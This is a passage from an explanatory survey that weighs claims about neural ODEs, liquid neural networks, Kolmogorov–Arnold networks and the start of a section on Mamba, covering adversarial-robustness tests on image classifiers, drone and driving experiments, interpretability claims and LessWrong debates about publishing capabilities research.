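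It's also unclear whether continuity made the neural ODE more robust. Yan and colleagues solved the equation with ten Euler steps of 0.1, so their neural ODE was in effect a residual network that applied one block ten times, while the convolutional network applied its corresponding block once. The two networks were matched in number of weights but not in depth or computation, and either might explain the difference in robustness. Dupont and colleagues had noted that Euler steps can let trajectories cross, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the networks in the experiment.

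Yan and colleagues then designed a more robust version called TisODE. It removes time from f and penalises the network if the state would keep moving after time T. If a changed input lies slightly further along the original trajectory, its output is the state that trajectory would reach shortly after T, which is close to the original output if the state has settled. This argument covers only changes along the trajectory, but an attacker can change the input in any direction. TisODE improved accuracy under PGD on ImgNet10 from 12.3% to 14.5%.

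### Stronger attacks

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, began with a more careful design. The state has two halves, and each determines how the other changes. The weights in one direction are the negative transpose of the weights in the other. Without the activation function, the design would only rotate the state, so the distance between two states would stay the same. Huang and colleagues proved that a version with the activation function is also stable, in the sense that sufficiently small changes to the input stay small, but the proof doesn't establish how small they must be.

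Their best network, a ResNet with a stabilised neural ODE as its first layer, was trained only on ordinary images. They compared it on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary ResNet trained on adversarial examples.

| Test | Stabilised neural ODE | Adversarially trained ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 91.57% | 76.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 62.35% | 45.24% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 55.43% | 44.70% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 39.77% |
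| SPSA | 11.68% | 65.97% |

The first three rows would have been remarkable, since robustness normally lowers accuracy on ordinary images. But the Carlini-Wagner attack, which follows the gradient of a different objective, fooled the network every time. SPSA doesn't use the network's gradient. It tries random changes to the image and uses the network's outputs to estimate which direction to move in. Its success is strong evidence that PGD was following a misleading gradient.

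Huang and colleagues argued that adaptive solvers disturb the gradient because their steps change with the image. These solvers estimate their own error and choose the length of each step accordingly. In one test on an ordinary neural ODE, the first step ended at time 0.262 at the start of an attack and at 0.244 after 1,000 rounds. Allowing the solver a larger error made these shifts bigger, and it also made the stabilised network look more robust to PGD.

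When they replaced the adaptive solver with a fixed-step one, accuracy under PGD fell to zero for both stabilised and ordinary neural ODEs. The change may have removed some real stability along with the masking, which weakens this evidence. The fixed-step solvers crossed the whole interval in a single step, and a single Euler step turns the block back into a residual layer, which the stability proof doesn't cover. The Carlini-Wagner and SPSA results are more convincing because those attacks left the solver unchanged.

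This explanation doesn't extend to Yan and colleagues' networks, whose steps were all the same length. The networks' advantage under attack might be real or might have some other cause. Yan and colleagues didn't try a gradient-free attack, which could have helped to settle the question. Even taken at face value, the advantage was much smaller than the benefit of adversarial training, according to Huang and colleagues. There is some evidence that neural ODEs cope better with random noise, but no good evidence that continuity stops a determined attacker. The claim about noise was still current in 2024, when *Continuous Learned Primal Dual*, an imaging paper, described neural ODEs as "known to be memory and parameter efficient and robust to noise".

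### An author's second thoughts

The inventors themselves came to doubt the claim about parameters. In December 2019 David Duvenaud, one of the four, gave an invited talk called *Reflecting on Neural ODEs* (2019) at a NeurIPS workshop where researchers looked back critically at their own work. Analytics India Magazine's *Noted ML Researcher Exposes His Own Paper At NeurIPS, Sets Healthy Precedent* reports that Duvenaud criticised the paper for untuned baselines and unsupported claims, and admitted dismissing early questions as technicalities. He also thought the catchy name had helped inflate the paper's reputation. The working title had been "Training Infinitesimally Layered Neural Networks By Back Propagating Through Blackbox ODE Solvers".

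The neural ODE matched a ResNet nearly three times its size, but a smaller ResNet might have done just as well. The only conventional network of similar size in the comparison was a simple multilayer perceptron from 1998, which had an error rate of 1.60%. In the current version of the paper, Chen and colleagues thank a reader for pointing out an unsupported claim about parameter efficiency.

They also thank Leonardo Vanni and five co-workers, who wrote a 2026 replication study, for finding an error in the number of times the solver evaluated f. The error went uncorrected for about eight years in one of the best-known papers in the field. Chen and colleagues had reported that the backward pass needed only about half as many evaluations as the forward pass, and took this as a sign that the adjoint method saved computation as well as memory.

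Duvenaud later moved into alignment research, leading Anthropic's Alignment Evaluations team during a sabbatical in 2023–2024, according to *David Duvenaud*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on AI risk, interviewed Duvenaud about "Gradual disempowerment", a paper arguing that humanity could lose control of its future even if AI systems faithfully follow instructions. But the 2019 talk came before this work and concerned the neural ODE paper's scientific standards, so it isn't an example of an alignment researcher judging a new architecture.

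### An argument about extrapolation

*The Extrapolation Problem*, a LessWrong post, argues that ordinary neural networks fail outside the range of their training data and that more data or computation won't fix this. Its author believed that neural ODEs could extrapolate, and so expected powerful AI sooner. The author also predicted that the first person to apply neural ODEs successfully to quantitative finance would become "obscenely rich".

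Chen and colleagues had offered some evidence that neural ODEs could extrapolate. They trained networks on noisy points from clockwise and anticlockwise spirals and tested how well they continued the curves. Given 30 points, a neural ODE had an average error of 0.164 and a recurrent network had 0.394. With 100 points, the errors were 0.135 and 0.181. But continuing a familiar kind of curve is much easier than the post's example of extrapolation, designing a transistor using only knowledge from 1930 or earlier.

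One commenter asked for leading benchmark results after 2019, which the post didn't provide. Others argued about universal approximation, the theorem that a large enough network can match any continuous function as closely as desired. A commenter who claimed to be a machine-learning professor replied that the theorem applies only to a bounded range of inputs, so it's basically about interpolation. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) explains that basic neural ODEs lack even this guarantee because their trajectories can't cross.

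Another commenter suggested that extrapolation might be unsafe, since it takes a system beyond the situations its existing judgement can check. On this view, an AI system should extend its range gradually, and a design that extrapolated boldly would be worrying. The post was wrong to treat neural ODEs as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, since leading language models continued to be built on the transformer.

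### Where the idea caught on

In April 2020, TWIML's podcast page *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations with David Duvenaud* still said ODEs had the potential to replace "the backbone" of neural networks. That didn't happen, but neural ODEs proved useful for problems that scientists already describe with differential equations.

The survey *Physics-Guided Deep Learning for Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes models that combine known equations with a neural network that learns the unknown terms. For a falling object, a scientist might write down the equation for gravity and let the network learn air resistance. Rackauckas (2020), in *Scientific Machine Learning*, argued that such combinations can extrapolate accurately from small amounts of data and remain interpretable. They are a more plausible route to extrapolation than continuity alone, because a correct physical law still holds outside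 the range of the training data. Continuous time also suits measurements taken at irregular intervals, such as those in medical records, and liquid networks applied it to control.

The idea has probably had its widest influence on programs that generate images and other data. Chen and colleagues described this use as "an unexpected side-benefit". Their generator, a continuous normalising flow, starts with random points and moves each one along a trajectory until the whole collection resembles the training data. Here it helps that trajectories can't cross, because each finished point leads back to exactly one starting point. The probability p of a point then changes according to a simple rule:

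d(log p)/dt = −tr(∂f/∂h)

The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. In the one-number example it is −2, so log p rises by 2 by time 1. The points end up in 0.135 of their original width, so they are 7.4 times as dense. Ordinary layers generally need a determinant instead, which takes far more computation when there are many dimensions. The team told Cai (2018), in *NeurIPS 2018 Best Paper Team*, that their first follow-up, FFJORD, was also a generator.

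Diffusion models, now a standard way to generate images, learn to remove noise a little at a time. Researchers later showed that an ODE can describe this process, so a solver can turn noise into a picture. A related method, flow matching, trains a network to predict how fast and in what direction each point moves, without running a solver during training. The network can be an ordinary convolutional network or a transformer. Researchers therefore borrowed the mathematics of neural ODEs more than the architecture, for reasons unrelated to robustness.

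## Were liquid networks as readable and reliable as claimed?

Liquid networks are small recurrent networks whose units follow differential equations, so they are closely related to neural ODEs. In 2020, researchers in Austria and at MIT, loosely inspired by a worm's nervous system, reported that 19 of these units could steer a car and that people could understand what each one did. In 2023, some of the same researchers reported that liquid networks could fly drones in surroundings unlike those in the training data, and one version of the design did well in those tests. But the readability claim didn't cover most of the driving network. The company the designers founded now builds its language models from other parts.

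### The liquid neuron

In an older design, the continuous-time recurrent network, each unit's state drifts back towards zero at a fixed rate unless its inputs push it elsewhere. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, let the inputs control the rate too. If x is a unit's state, I is the input and f is a small neural network with positive outputs, then:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f(x, I)) × x + f(x, I) × A

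Training sets τ and A. The unit's time constant, τ/(1 + τf), is how long the unit takes to cover about 63% of the distance to the value it is approaching. The networks are called "liquid" because this time constant changes with the input.

Suppose τ is 1 second and A is 1. When f is 0.25, the unit's value moves toward 0.2 with a time constant of 0.8 seconds. When f is 4, it moves toward 0.8 with a time constant of 0.2 seconds, so a strong input moves it further and makes it respond four times as fast. The weights do not change. MIT EECS's *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks* describes the networks as able to "continuously adapt to new data inputs", which readers could easily take to mean that they keep learning after training.

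Hasani and colleagues proved that a unit's state stays within fixed limits however large its input becomes. The output is therefore limited too, but a steering command can be within the limits and still be wrong. The liquid network beat an LSTM and three other recurrent designs on four of seven prediction tasks, sometimes narrowly. It came last on one of the others, recognising what a person was doing, with 95.67% accuracy. The researchers also warned that the network needed a lot of time and memory and wasn't an obvious choice for tasks with long-term dependencies.

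A later version, the closed-form continuous-time (CfC) network, replaces the slow numerical solver with a formula that approximates the solution. The formula blends the outputs of two small networks in proportions that depend on the input and the elapsed time. According to *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026), this reduces the computation needed to about that of an LSTM.

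### The 19-neuron driver

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, connected 19 liquid neurons in a sparse pattern modelled on the worm *C. elegans*. They called this layout a neural circuit policy, or NCP. Twelve interneurons receive information about the road and pass it to six command neurons, which also connect to one another and so provide memory. A single motor neuron produces the steering command.

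Convolutional layers reduce the camera image to 32 numbers, and the 19-neuron NCP receives only those. In IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), the team says the whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters and explains that the convolutional part selects the parts of the image that matter. When several of the same researchers rebuilt the 19-neuron controller for a later study, it had 1,833 parameters. If the original was similar, about 98% of the system's parameters were in the convolutional layers. Even so, Yuan (2020) reports that the whole system was 63 times smaller than a leading convolutional network.

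The team told IST Austria that they could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. Even if that is true of the 19 neurons, it doesn't explain how the system turns an image into the 32 numbers. The system could mistake a shadow for a kerb during that step, before the 19 neurons receive any input.

The evidence for robustness came from tests in which the networks drove a real car with random noise added to the camera images. The LSTM had best predicted human steering on recorded drives, but it drove badly with the noise, while the NCP drove much better. However, the tests took place on a private track that was narrower than public roads and had no lane markings. The designers found that no network, including theirs, drove well there after training only on public roads, so they trained new versions on recordings from the track. The tests therefore measured resistance to noise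 on a familiar track and provide little evidence about performance on unfamiliar roads.

### The drone tests

In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) tested how well neural networks could fly a drone in unfamiliar surroundings. They recorded a human pilot flying a drone towards objects in a wood in several seasons, and trained six kinds of network to imitate the pilot using only camera images. Each network received the images through convolutional layers of the same design. To enlarge the training data, they varied the brightness, contrast and colour of the images, and cropped still pictures to simulate an approach to the target.

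In the main test, the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair. To succeed, it had to come within 2 metres and keep the chair in the centre of the camera image for 10 seconds. Each network flew the drone 40 times in each of four places: the original wood, another part of the wood, a campus lawn with buildings nearby, and a brick patio with other chairs, some of them red. The table gives the success rates.

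| Network | Original wood | Other wood | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP (liquid) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ODE-RNN and GRU-ODE combine recurrent networks with neural ODEs, and TCN applies convolution across time. TCN failed even in the original forest, so its other scores don't measure how well it handles new surroundings.

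The CfC beat the LSTM by a wide margin in both unfamiliar places, and it also did better in other tests. From 20 metres away, twice the usual starting distance, the CfC reached the chair in nine flights out of ten and the LSTM in none. In a test with three chairs to visit in turn, the CfC completed 14 runs out of 20, more than twice as many as the best non-liquid network. In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues later trained liquid networks in a simulated indoor scene and flew them successfully outdoors.

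The results were less impressive for the original liquid equation, which the NCP uses. Chahine and colleagues write that this level of robustness is "exclusive to liquid networks" in both versions, but on the lawn the NCP succeeded in 23 flights and the LSTM in 25. They also chose one trained network of each design for the test flights. Forty flights show how reliable that network was, but training the same design again might have produced a better or worse one.

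The designers attribute the success to causality. In a talk called *Liquid Neural Networks*, Hasani (2021) said that these networks capture the true causal structure of their data and can therefore work outside the training distribution. An MIT news article, Zewe's *These neural networks know what they're doing* (2021), made a similar claim. The argument relies on a proof that, if f meets a few mathematical conditions, the liquid equation has the form of a dynamic causal model, a tool for studying how one part of a system influences another. But a liquid network with random weights can meet those conditions too, so the proof can't show that a trained network has learned the right causes. The flight results also don't fit the explanation well. The proof concerns the original equation, yet the NCP did no better than the LSTM on the lawn, while the CfC, which only approximates that equation,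 did much better than both.

### The LessWrong thread

In May 2023 a LessWrong user who had seen a video from MIT asked whether the liquid network results were too good to be true. The user summarised the team as claiming that 19 neurons could do driving tasks that had previously needed 10,000, that people could read the network more easily, and that this might make safety certification possible.

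One commenter replied that success outside the training distribution would be a "huge deal for alignment". They suggested combining such a network with imitative amplification, a proposal to train an AI system to imitate a person who has AI assistants. They thought the result would probably be aligned if doing well in new situations meant that the network hadn't developed unwanted goals of its own. That assumption is very uncertain, and the drone tests provide little evidence for it, since a network with the wrong goal might navigate unfamiliar places just as skilfully as one with the right goal.

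The patio test came closest to examining what target the networks had learned, because a drone that had only learned to fly towards red objects could have chosen the wrong chair. The best network failed on about a third of its patio flights, though some failures may have had other causes. Another commenter's description of the work as "pure capabilities" fits the evidence better.

Other commenters denied that fewer neurons make a network easier to read. If a few neurons do a complicated job, each may have to represent several things at once. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers support this objection, since they had few connections per unit but many units. The NCP is also sparse, which probably helps readability more than its small number of neurons does.

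The designers had some evidence that individual neurons were readable. Hasani showed one whose time constant varied with the steering angle. But steering was the network's only output, so some neurons would probably vary with it in any network that could drive. The pattern also doesn't show how the neuron would behave on an unfamiliar road.

They also used attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the convolutional layers. In the drone study, the maps of both liquid networks focused on the chair more clearly than those of the other networks. But in some flights, the drone failed to reach the chair even though the LSTM's map showed that the network had detected it. An attention map can therefore show which parts of an image influence a network without explaining what the network does next.

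### Small networks of equal size

A more sceptical commenter, who had only skimmed the video, thought it was more salesmanship than explanation. This person pointed out that self-driving cars first appeared in the 1980s and that keeping in lane is easy if 99% reliability is enough, then asked how a liquid network would compare with a small recurrent network. A blogger from outside the field, in a post called *liquid*, couldn't decide from the publicity whether the networks were "really the real deal or not".

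Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024) answered this well for driving in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?*. They compared liquid neurons with ordinary continuous-time neurons, with both sparse NCP wiring and full connections, in a simulator built from recordings of real roads. Four of their five networks never left the road in 125 drives per season, even with moderate noise in the images. This supports the commenter's point that the task is easy, although the drone flights were clearly harder.

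The fifth network, which did crash, had 64 fully connected ordinary neurons. It was the same kind of network that Lechner and colleagues had used as a baseline in 2020, when they compared it with a sparse liquid network. That comparison changed the neurons and the wiring together. The 2024 study separated them:

| Neurons | Wiring | Parameters | Error | Error, weighted towards sharp bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
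| 19 liquid | Sparse | 1,833 | 0.173 | 0.011 |
| 64 ordinary | Sparse | 1,828 | 0.163 | 0.012 |
| 64 ordinary | Full | 8,320 | 0.219 | 0.018 |

The two sparse networks had almost the same number of parameters, and their errors differed by less than the variation between training runs. The 19 liquid neurons had as many parameters as 64 ordinary ones because each liquid connection is more complicated, so the number of neurons is a misleading measure of simplicity. Farsang and colleagues still concluded that liquid neurons brought noticeable improvements, but much of the advantage over the 2020 baseline probably came from the wiring. Four of the six researchers had worked on the 2020 paper, so they had little reason to favour the ordinary neurons.

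No independent group appears to have repeated the drone flights, and no regulator appears to have certified a liquid network for a safety-critical use. Readable control neurons wouldn't be enough for certification, since an inspector would also need to know when the convolutional layers fail.

### What Liquid AI builds

One forum commenter doubted that liquid networks would suit language, because their equations describe continuous change and words are discrete. The designers' own company later gave this doubt some support. Hasani, Lechner and two MIT colleagues, Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus, founded Liquid AI in 2023 to develop AI models commercially. The company calls its language models Liquid Foundation Models.

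Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) explains how the company chose an architecture for its second-generation models, which it designed for phones and laptops. The candidates included CfC layers, several kinds of state-space layer, and Liquid-S4, which *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025) describes as a hybrid of liquid and state-space designs. Engineers trained candidate models, scored them on more than 50 tests of abilities such as reasoning and following instructions, and measured their speed and memory use on real devices.

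The search repeatedly chose a mixture of short convolutions and attention. The 1.2-billion-parameter model has ten convolution layers and six attention layers, and the 2.6-billion-parameter model has 22 and eight. If h is the input to a convolution layer, the layer computes three new vectors from it, B, C and h̃, and then its output o:

o = Linear(C × Conv(B × h̃))

B and C are gates that strengthen or weaken each number in the vectors they multiply. The convolution mixes information from three neighbouring positions in the text, and the final linear step multiplies the result by learned weights. LFM2 has no differential equation or time constant. Its gates depend on the input, as f does in a liquid neuron, but LSTMs had input-dependent gates long before liquid networks did. Apart from the name, LFM2 therefore keeps almost nothing that was distinctive about liquid networks.

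Liquid AI found that adding state-space layers, linear attention or more convolutions didn't improve overall quality and usually made the models slower or increased their memory use. The comparison doesn't list liquid layers separately, so it's unclear how close they came to being useful. A search for fast language models on phones is also weak evidence about whether liquid networks are good at flying drones.

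The name still causes confusion. The survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) says LFM2 scaled up "liquid-inspired architectures", and judging adoption by such descriptions would wrongly suggest that liquid networks had succeeded in language models. The original idea is still used in academic research, where *Liquid Gated Attention* (2026) combines liquid gating with attention.

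## Did Kolmogorov–Arnold networks make neural networks understandable?

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, learns a separate curve for each connection between units, whereas a multilayer perceptron (MLP) learns a single weight. Researchers at MIT, Caltech and Northeastern University announced the design in April 2024 and reported that it was more accurate and easier to interpret than MLPs. People can read exact formulas off small KANs, which is useful in some scientific work. But much of the accuracy advantage disappeared when other researchers compared the two designs at equal size and computation. A small language model built with KANs contains hundreds of thousands of curves, and seeing them all doesn't explain what the model does.

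### A curve on every connection

The design takes its name from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. On a bounded range of inputs, any continuous function of n variables equals some combination of additions and functions of a single variable:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σⱼ Φⱼ(Σᵢ φᵢⱼ(xᵢ))

Here i runs from 1 to n and j runs from 1 to 2n + 1. Each φ transforms one input, and the inner sums add the results. Each Φ then transforms one of those sums, and the outer sum gives the answer. With two inputs, five inner sums are enough.

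This looks like a plan for a neural network, but the one-variable functions can be so jagged, even fractal, that a network couldn't learn them in practice. Machine-learning researchers had therefore mostly dismissed the theorem as useless to them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, were more optimistic, because functions in science are often smooth and extra layers might keep the curves smooth too. They treated the inner sum as a layer and stacked as many layers as they liked:

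yⱼ = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ(xᵢ)

A KAN's connections apply curves and its units only add the results, whereas an MLP's units apply a fixed curve to a weighted sum of their inputs. Each curve in a KAN is mainly a spline, a smooth line made of short polynomial pieces, and training adjusts its shape. A user can divide the spline into more pieces partway through training to make it more precise. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem covers only a two-layer network whose curves may be jagged, so it doesn't guarantee that a network of smooth splines can represent a given function well.

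### Reading a formula off a network

Liu and colleagues trained a KAN with five units in its middle layer to multiply two numbers, and pruning left two of those units. One unit adds x and y, and its outgoing curve squares the total. The other adds the squares of x and y, and its outgoing curve is a downward-sloping straight line. The network therefore multiplies using the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). If x is 3 and y is 4, the first unit holds 7 and contributes half of 49, which is 24.5. The second holds 25 and contributes −12.5, so the output is 12.

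Recovering an unknown formula takes more steps. Suppose the data come from e^(sin(πx) + y²), but the user doesn't know this.

1. The user trains a KAN with five middle units, with a penalty for large curves and for spreading the work over many of them. Four of the five units end up doing almost nothing.
2. The software removes each unit unless its largest incoming curve and its largest outgoing curve both have an average size above 0.01. One middle unit remains.
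3. The three remaining curves look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. The user matches each to a named function g, and the software finds the numbers a, b, c and d that bring c × g(ax + b) + d closest to the curve.
4. The user trains those numbers further. The error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, which shows that the formula is right, and the software prints e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)).

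Even a correct network can be hard to recognise. For Einstein's rule for adding velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv), Liu and colleagues designed a five-layer KAN by hand, but training and pruning produced one with two layers. Two layers are enough because the formula equals tanh(artanh u + artanh v), a shortcut that uses what physicists call rapidity. A physicist might welcome the shortcut, but Liu and colleagues noted that squeezing information into so few units can make a network harder to interpret.

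### The claims about accuracy

Liu and colleagues made their boldest claim about scaling. They proved that a KAN's error can shrink with the fourth power of the number of pieces in its splines, however many inputs there are, so doubling the pieces would cut the error to a sixteenth. An older theory predicts an exponent of 4/n for a function of n inputs, so with 100 inputs, doubling a network's parameters would reduce its error by only about 3%. This is an example of the curse of dimensionality, in which problems rapidly get harder as the number of inputs grows. However, the proof assumes that the function can be represented with smooth curves, and the bound contains a constant that may grow with the number of inputs. The first experiments used five functions that the researchers already knew had such a representation.

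On a standard differential equation, a KAN with about 100 parameters had an error of 10⁻⁷, while an MLP with about 10,000 had an error of 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues cautioned that the KAN may have had an advantage because the solution was a simple formula. They also noted that KANs typically took ten times as long to train. On a collection of equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, KANs and MLPs did about equally well on average.

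The most striking comparison came from knot theory. A DeepMind team had trained an MLP with about 300,000 parameters to predict a property of knots, called the signature, from 17 other properties, with 78.0% accuracy. A KAN with about 200 parameters reached 81.6%, and a diagram of its curves made it easy to see which inputs mattered most. But soon after the KAN paper appeared, a lab at Georgia Tech found that an MLP with only 60 parameters could reach 80%. The DeepMind network had been far larger than the task required, so the comparison revealed little about KANs. The convolutional network in the first capsule paper had also been a poor baseline.

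The knot formulas were also less readable than the diagram. DeepMind's mathematicians had found a simple fraction that predicts the signature with 83.1% accuracy. The best KAN formula scored 84.0%, but it is made of nested sines, tangents and exponentials. Liu and colleagues got a formula resembling the mathematicians' only when they told the software to look for a ratio of polynomials. In a wider search for relations among the knot properties, they rediscovered several known relations but found no new ones.

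### How the abstract changed

The first version of the abstract says that KANs outperform MLPs "in terms of accuracy and interpretability", without limiting the claim to any kind of task. By June 2024, Liu and colleagues had added "on small-scale AI + Science tasks". They had also removed the word "much" from a comparison of "much smaller" KANs with "much larger" MLPs. The revised version credits the Georgia Tech lab with the 60-parameter result.

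The ICLR version of *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends KANs "especially when interpretability is desired" and says in its abstract that they can be slower to train. In one test, a KAN took ten to sixteen times as long to reproduce a picture as an MLP with about as many parameters, though its picture was much more accurate. The paper also says that the fast scaling shouldn't be expected in every application, and reports that KANs came second to last on a benchmark for finding formulas, the task for which they seem best suited. Liu and colleagues attribute this ranking to the flexibility of KANs, which can fit data that no simple formula describes. The abstract still claims greater accuracy than MLPs, but only for fitting functions and solving differential equations.

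These changes are to the researchers' credit, but many people had read the first version by then.

### The LessWrong thread

The LessWrong user Gunnar_Zarncke (2024), in *KAN*, shared the first abstract on 1 May 2024. A commenter called wecacuee, who had written a review of the paper, considered it good but "more hype than substance" and made four criticisms:

- MLPs can also be said to learn their activation functions, depending on what counts as one.
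- The paper makes almost no use of the theorem in its title.
- A KAN is just an MLP with splines as its activation functions.
- KANs don't escape the curse of dimensionality, and if they did, MLPs would too.

The second and third criticisms have held up well. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the design as inspired by the theorem "rather than dictated" by it. In the conference version, Liu and colleagues call it "a reasonable criticism" that KANs can be rewritten as MLPs and vice versa. The fourth criticism is too strong as a reply to the proof. The proof holds for functions with a smooth representation, but nobody knows how many useful functions have one.

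Another commenter, mako yass, pointed out that the scaling claim was based on the number of parameters and ignored computation, although a spline takes more work to evaluate than a weight. Nathan Helm-Burger was more enthusiastic, particularly about evidence that KANs keep old skills while learning new ones. Two others replied that forgetting was already mostly solved in large pretrained models.

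### Should people publicise promising designs?

One commenter on the thread asked whether the paper was "a massive exfohazard" and whether anyone should have published it. An exfohazard is information that is harmless for one person to know but dangerous if it spreads widely, and the usual example is an insight that makes AI more capable. Mateusz Bagiński guessed that Max Tegmark, a co-author of the paper who also campaigns on AI risk, would say that designs that are both more powerful and more interpretable are good on balance. The commenter momom2 answered that the paper wasn't dangerous, since it didn't show that KANs could replace MLPs. Gunnar_Zarncke later added a note calling the post controversial and linking to an appeal to stop publishing AI research.

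People who favour silence argue that researchers must learn to align superintelligent AI before anyone builds it. They therefore judge a publication by whether it helps alignment more than capabilities. Far more people and money go into capabilities, and a company that cares only about performance can use a better understanding of its models to improve them. Someone who warns that an idea is dangerous also tells people that it may be powerful. Even when a paper is already public, posting about it can alert someone who would otherwise have missed it.

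Their opponents reply that ideas are plentiful and that AI companies ignore most of them until someone shows that they work. They also think that secrecy would harm safety research more than capabilities research. Suppose there are ten capabilities researchers for every equally able safety researcher. If all the safety researchers switched sides, capabilities research would speed up by only 10%, but if secrecy made safety researchers half as productive, safety research would slow down by half. This calculation assumes that safety research rarely produces unusually valuable capabilities insights. Some people dispute this, pointing out that training on human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop, turned erratic text predictors into popular products.

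The case for staying silent about KANs was weak, because the paper was already public and a short forum post added little to the publicity that eight researchers at well-known universities could attract. The argument would be stronger for an unpublished insight backed by strong evidence. Tegmark's supposed defence was also incomplete, because both the benefit and the danger depended on whether KANs would work in large models. The 2025 thread on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model included a similar exchange about publicity.

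### Comparisons at equal size

A KAN layer with three-piece cubic splines has about nine parameters per connection, compared with one in an MLP. *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, July 2024) compared the two designs at equal numbers of parameters and, separately, at equal amounts of computation. MLPs did better on all eight image datasets, both audio datasets, six of eight general machine-learning datasets and one of two text tasks. The other text task had no clear winner.

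KANs did better at fitting formulas, which was the original paper's focus. With equal parameters, they won on seven of eight formulas. mako yass's question was a good one, because with equal computation they won on only two, lost on one and roughly tied on the other five.

Yu and colleagues then gave the MLPs spline activation functions, and these MLPs matched or beat KANs on every formula. This suggests that the KANs' advantage came from learning the curves and had little to do with putting them on the connections. Splines barely helped MLPs with images.

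The claim that KANs keep old skills while learning new ones also failed a harder test. Liu and colleagues had trained a KAN to fit a curve with five humps, one hump at a time. Each piece of a spline affects only a small stretch of the curve, so learning a new hump left the others intact. Yu and colleagues trained networks on three groups of handwritten digits in turn. At the largest size they tried, the KAN finished with 95% accuracy on the last group and 0% on the first two. The MLP finished with 88% on the last group and 74% and 65% on the others. Images of different digits share most of their pixel values, so training on new digits can alter the parts of the splines that were fitted to earlier ones.

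More recent comparisons are mixed. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports that KANs were more accurate on 9 of 12 classification datasets. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate, though the best KAN was much smaller and faster to train. A physics study, *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026), helps explain the disagreement. Its KAN clearly beat an MLP with default settings, but giving the MLP a better activation function and learning rate removed at least eight-ninths of the gap. Which design then did better depended on whether the comparison limited the number of training rounds or the training time. The study still recommends KANs as the safer default for that problem, because they used their parameters more efficiently over a wide range of sizes and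 tended to succeed more often in the same number of training rounds.

### KANs inside transformers

Liu and colleagues suggested replacing the MLPs inside transformers with KANs. According to *FlashKAT* (2025), the original design works poorly in transformers because it needs more parameters and computation, its splines run inefficiently on graphics processors, and large KANs are unstable in training. The Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer addresses these problems by replacing the splines with ratios of polynomials and making groups of connections share a curve. It did well at recognising images, but sharing curves makes it more like an MLP.

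In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) tested interpretability and performance separately. They first trained a six-layer transformer, with KANs in place of its MLPs, on 60,000 short exchanges in the persona of a fish. They could plot all 884,736 of its learned curves, and removing the least active fifth barely affected its predictions. But a similar share of an MLP's units could be removed with just as little effect.

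The curves also looked simple mainly because the splines were coarse. When each spline had two pieces, a short list of basic functions closely matched 93% of the most active curves. With ten pieces, the share fell to 13%, although the model predicted text about equally well. Still, unlike an MLP, a KAN is divided into separate curves that are exact parts of its computation, so a researcher can remove or edit one and see what happens.

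To compare performance, Alves and Vicente trained several designs on about ten million words, with ten runs for each of the main ones. They then tested how often each model favored the grammatical sentence in each of nearly 60,000 pairs. All the main designs averaged between 62.4% and 63.1%. One KAN variant had a small advantage, but this reversed on a supplementary test. In a larger trial with 286 million parameters, that variant did worse than a modern MLP of the kind large commercial language models generally use.

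KANs have found more use in science. The review *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes KANs that forecast satellite traffic, predict how sand deforms under load and estimate the properties of electrolytes. The inputs in such problems are quantities that scientists already understand, so they can learn something from a curve that relates pressure to strain. Inside a language model, a curve connects two numbers whose meaning nobody knows, and even a perfect formula for the curve doesn't explain what they mean. The 19 neurons of the liquid driving network had a similar limitation, since their inputs came from convolutional layers that nobody had explained.

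## What did Mamba and other state-space models change for safety research?

State-space models read a sequence one element at a time and keep a memory of fixed size, so they need much less computation than transformers to write long texts. The best-known of them, Mamba, appeared in December 2023, and its designers reported that it predicted text as well as strong transformers of the same size. Some readers worried that interpretability research had helped to create it, that its long memory would make AI agents more dangerous, or that tools built for transformers wouldn't work on it, though the tools mostly did. Pure state-space models turned out to be poor at recalling exact details, so developers now combine state-space layers with attention in hybrid models.

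### The state-space layer

The layer borrows its equations from control theory:

h′ = Ah + Bx and y = Ch

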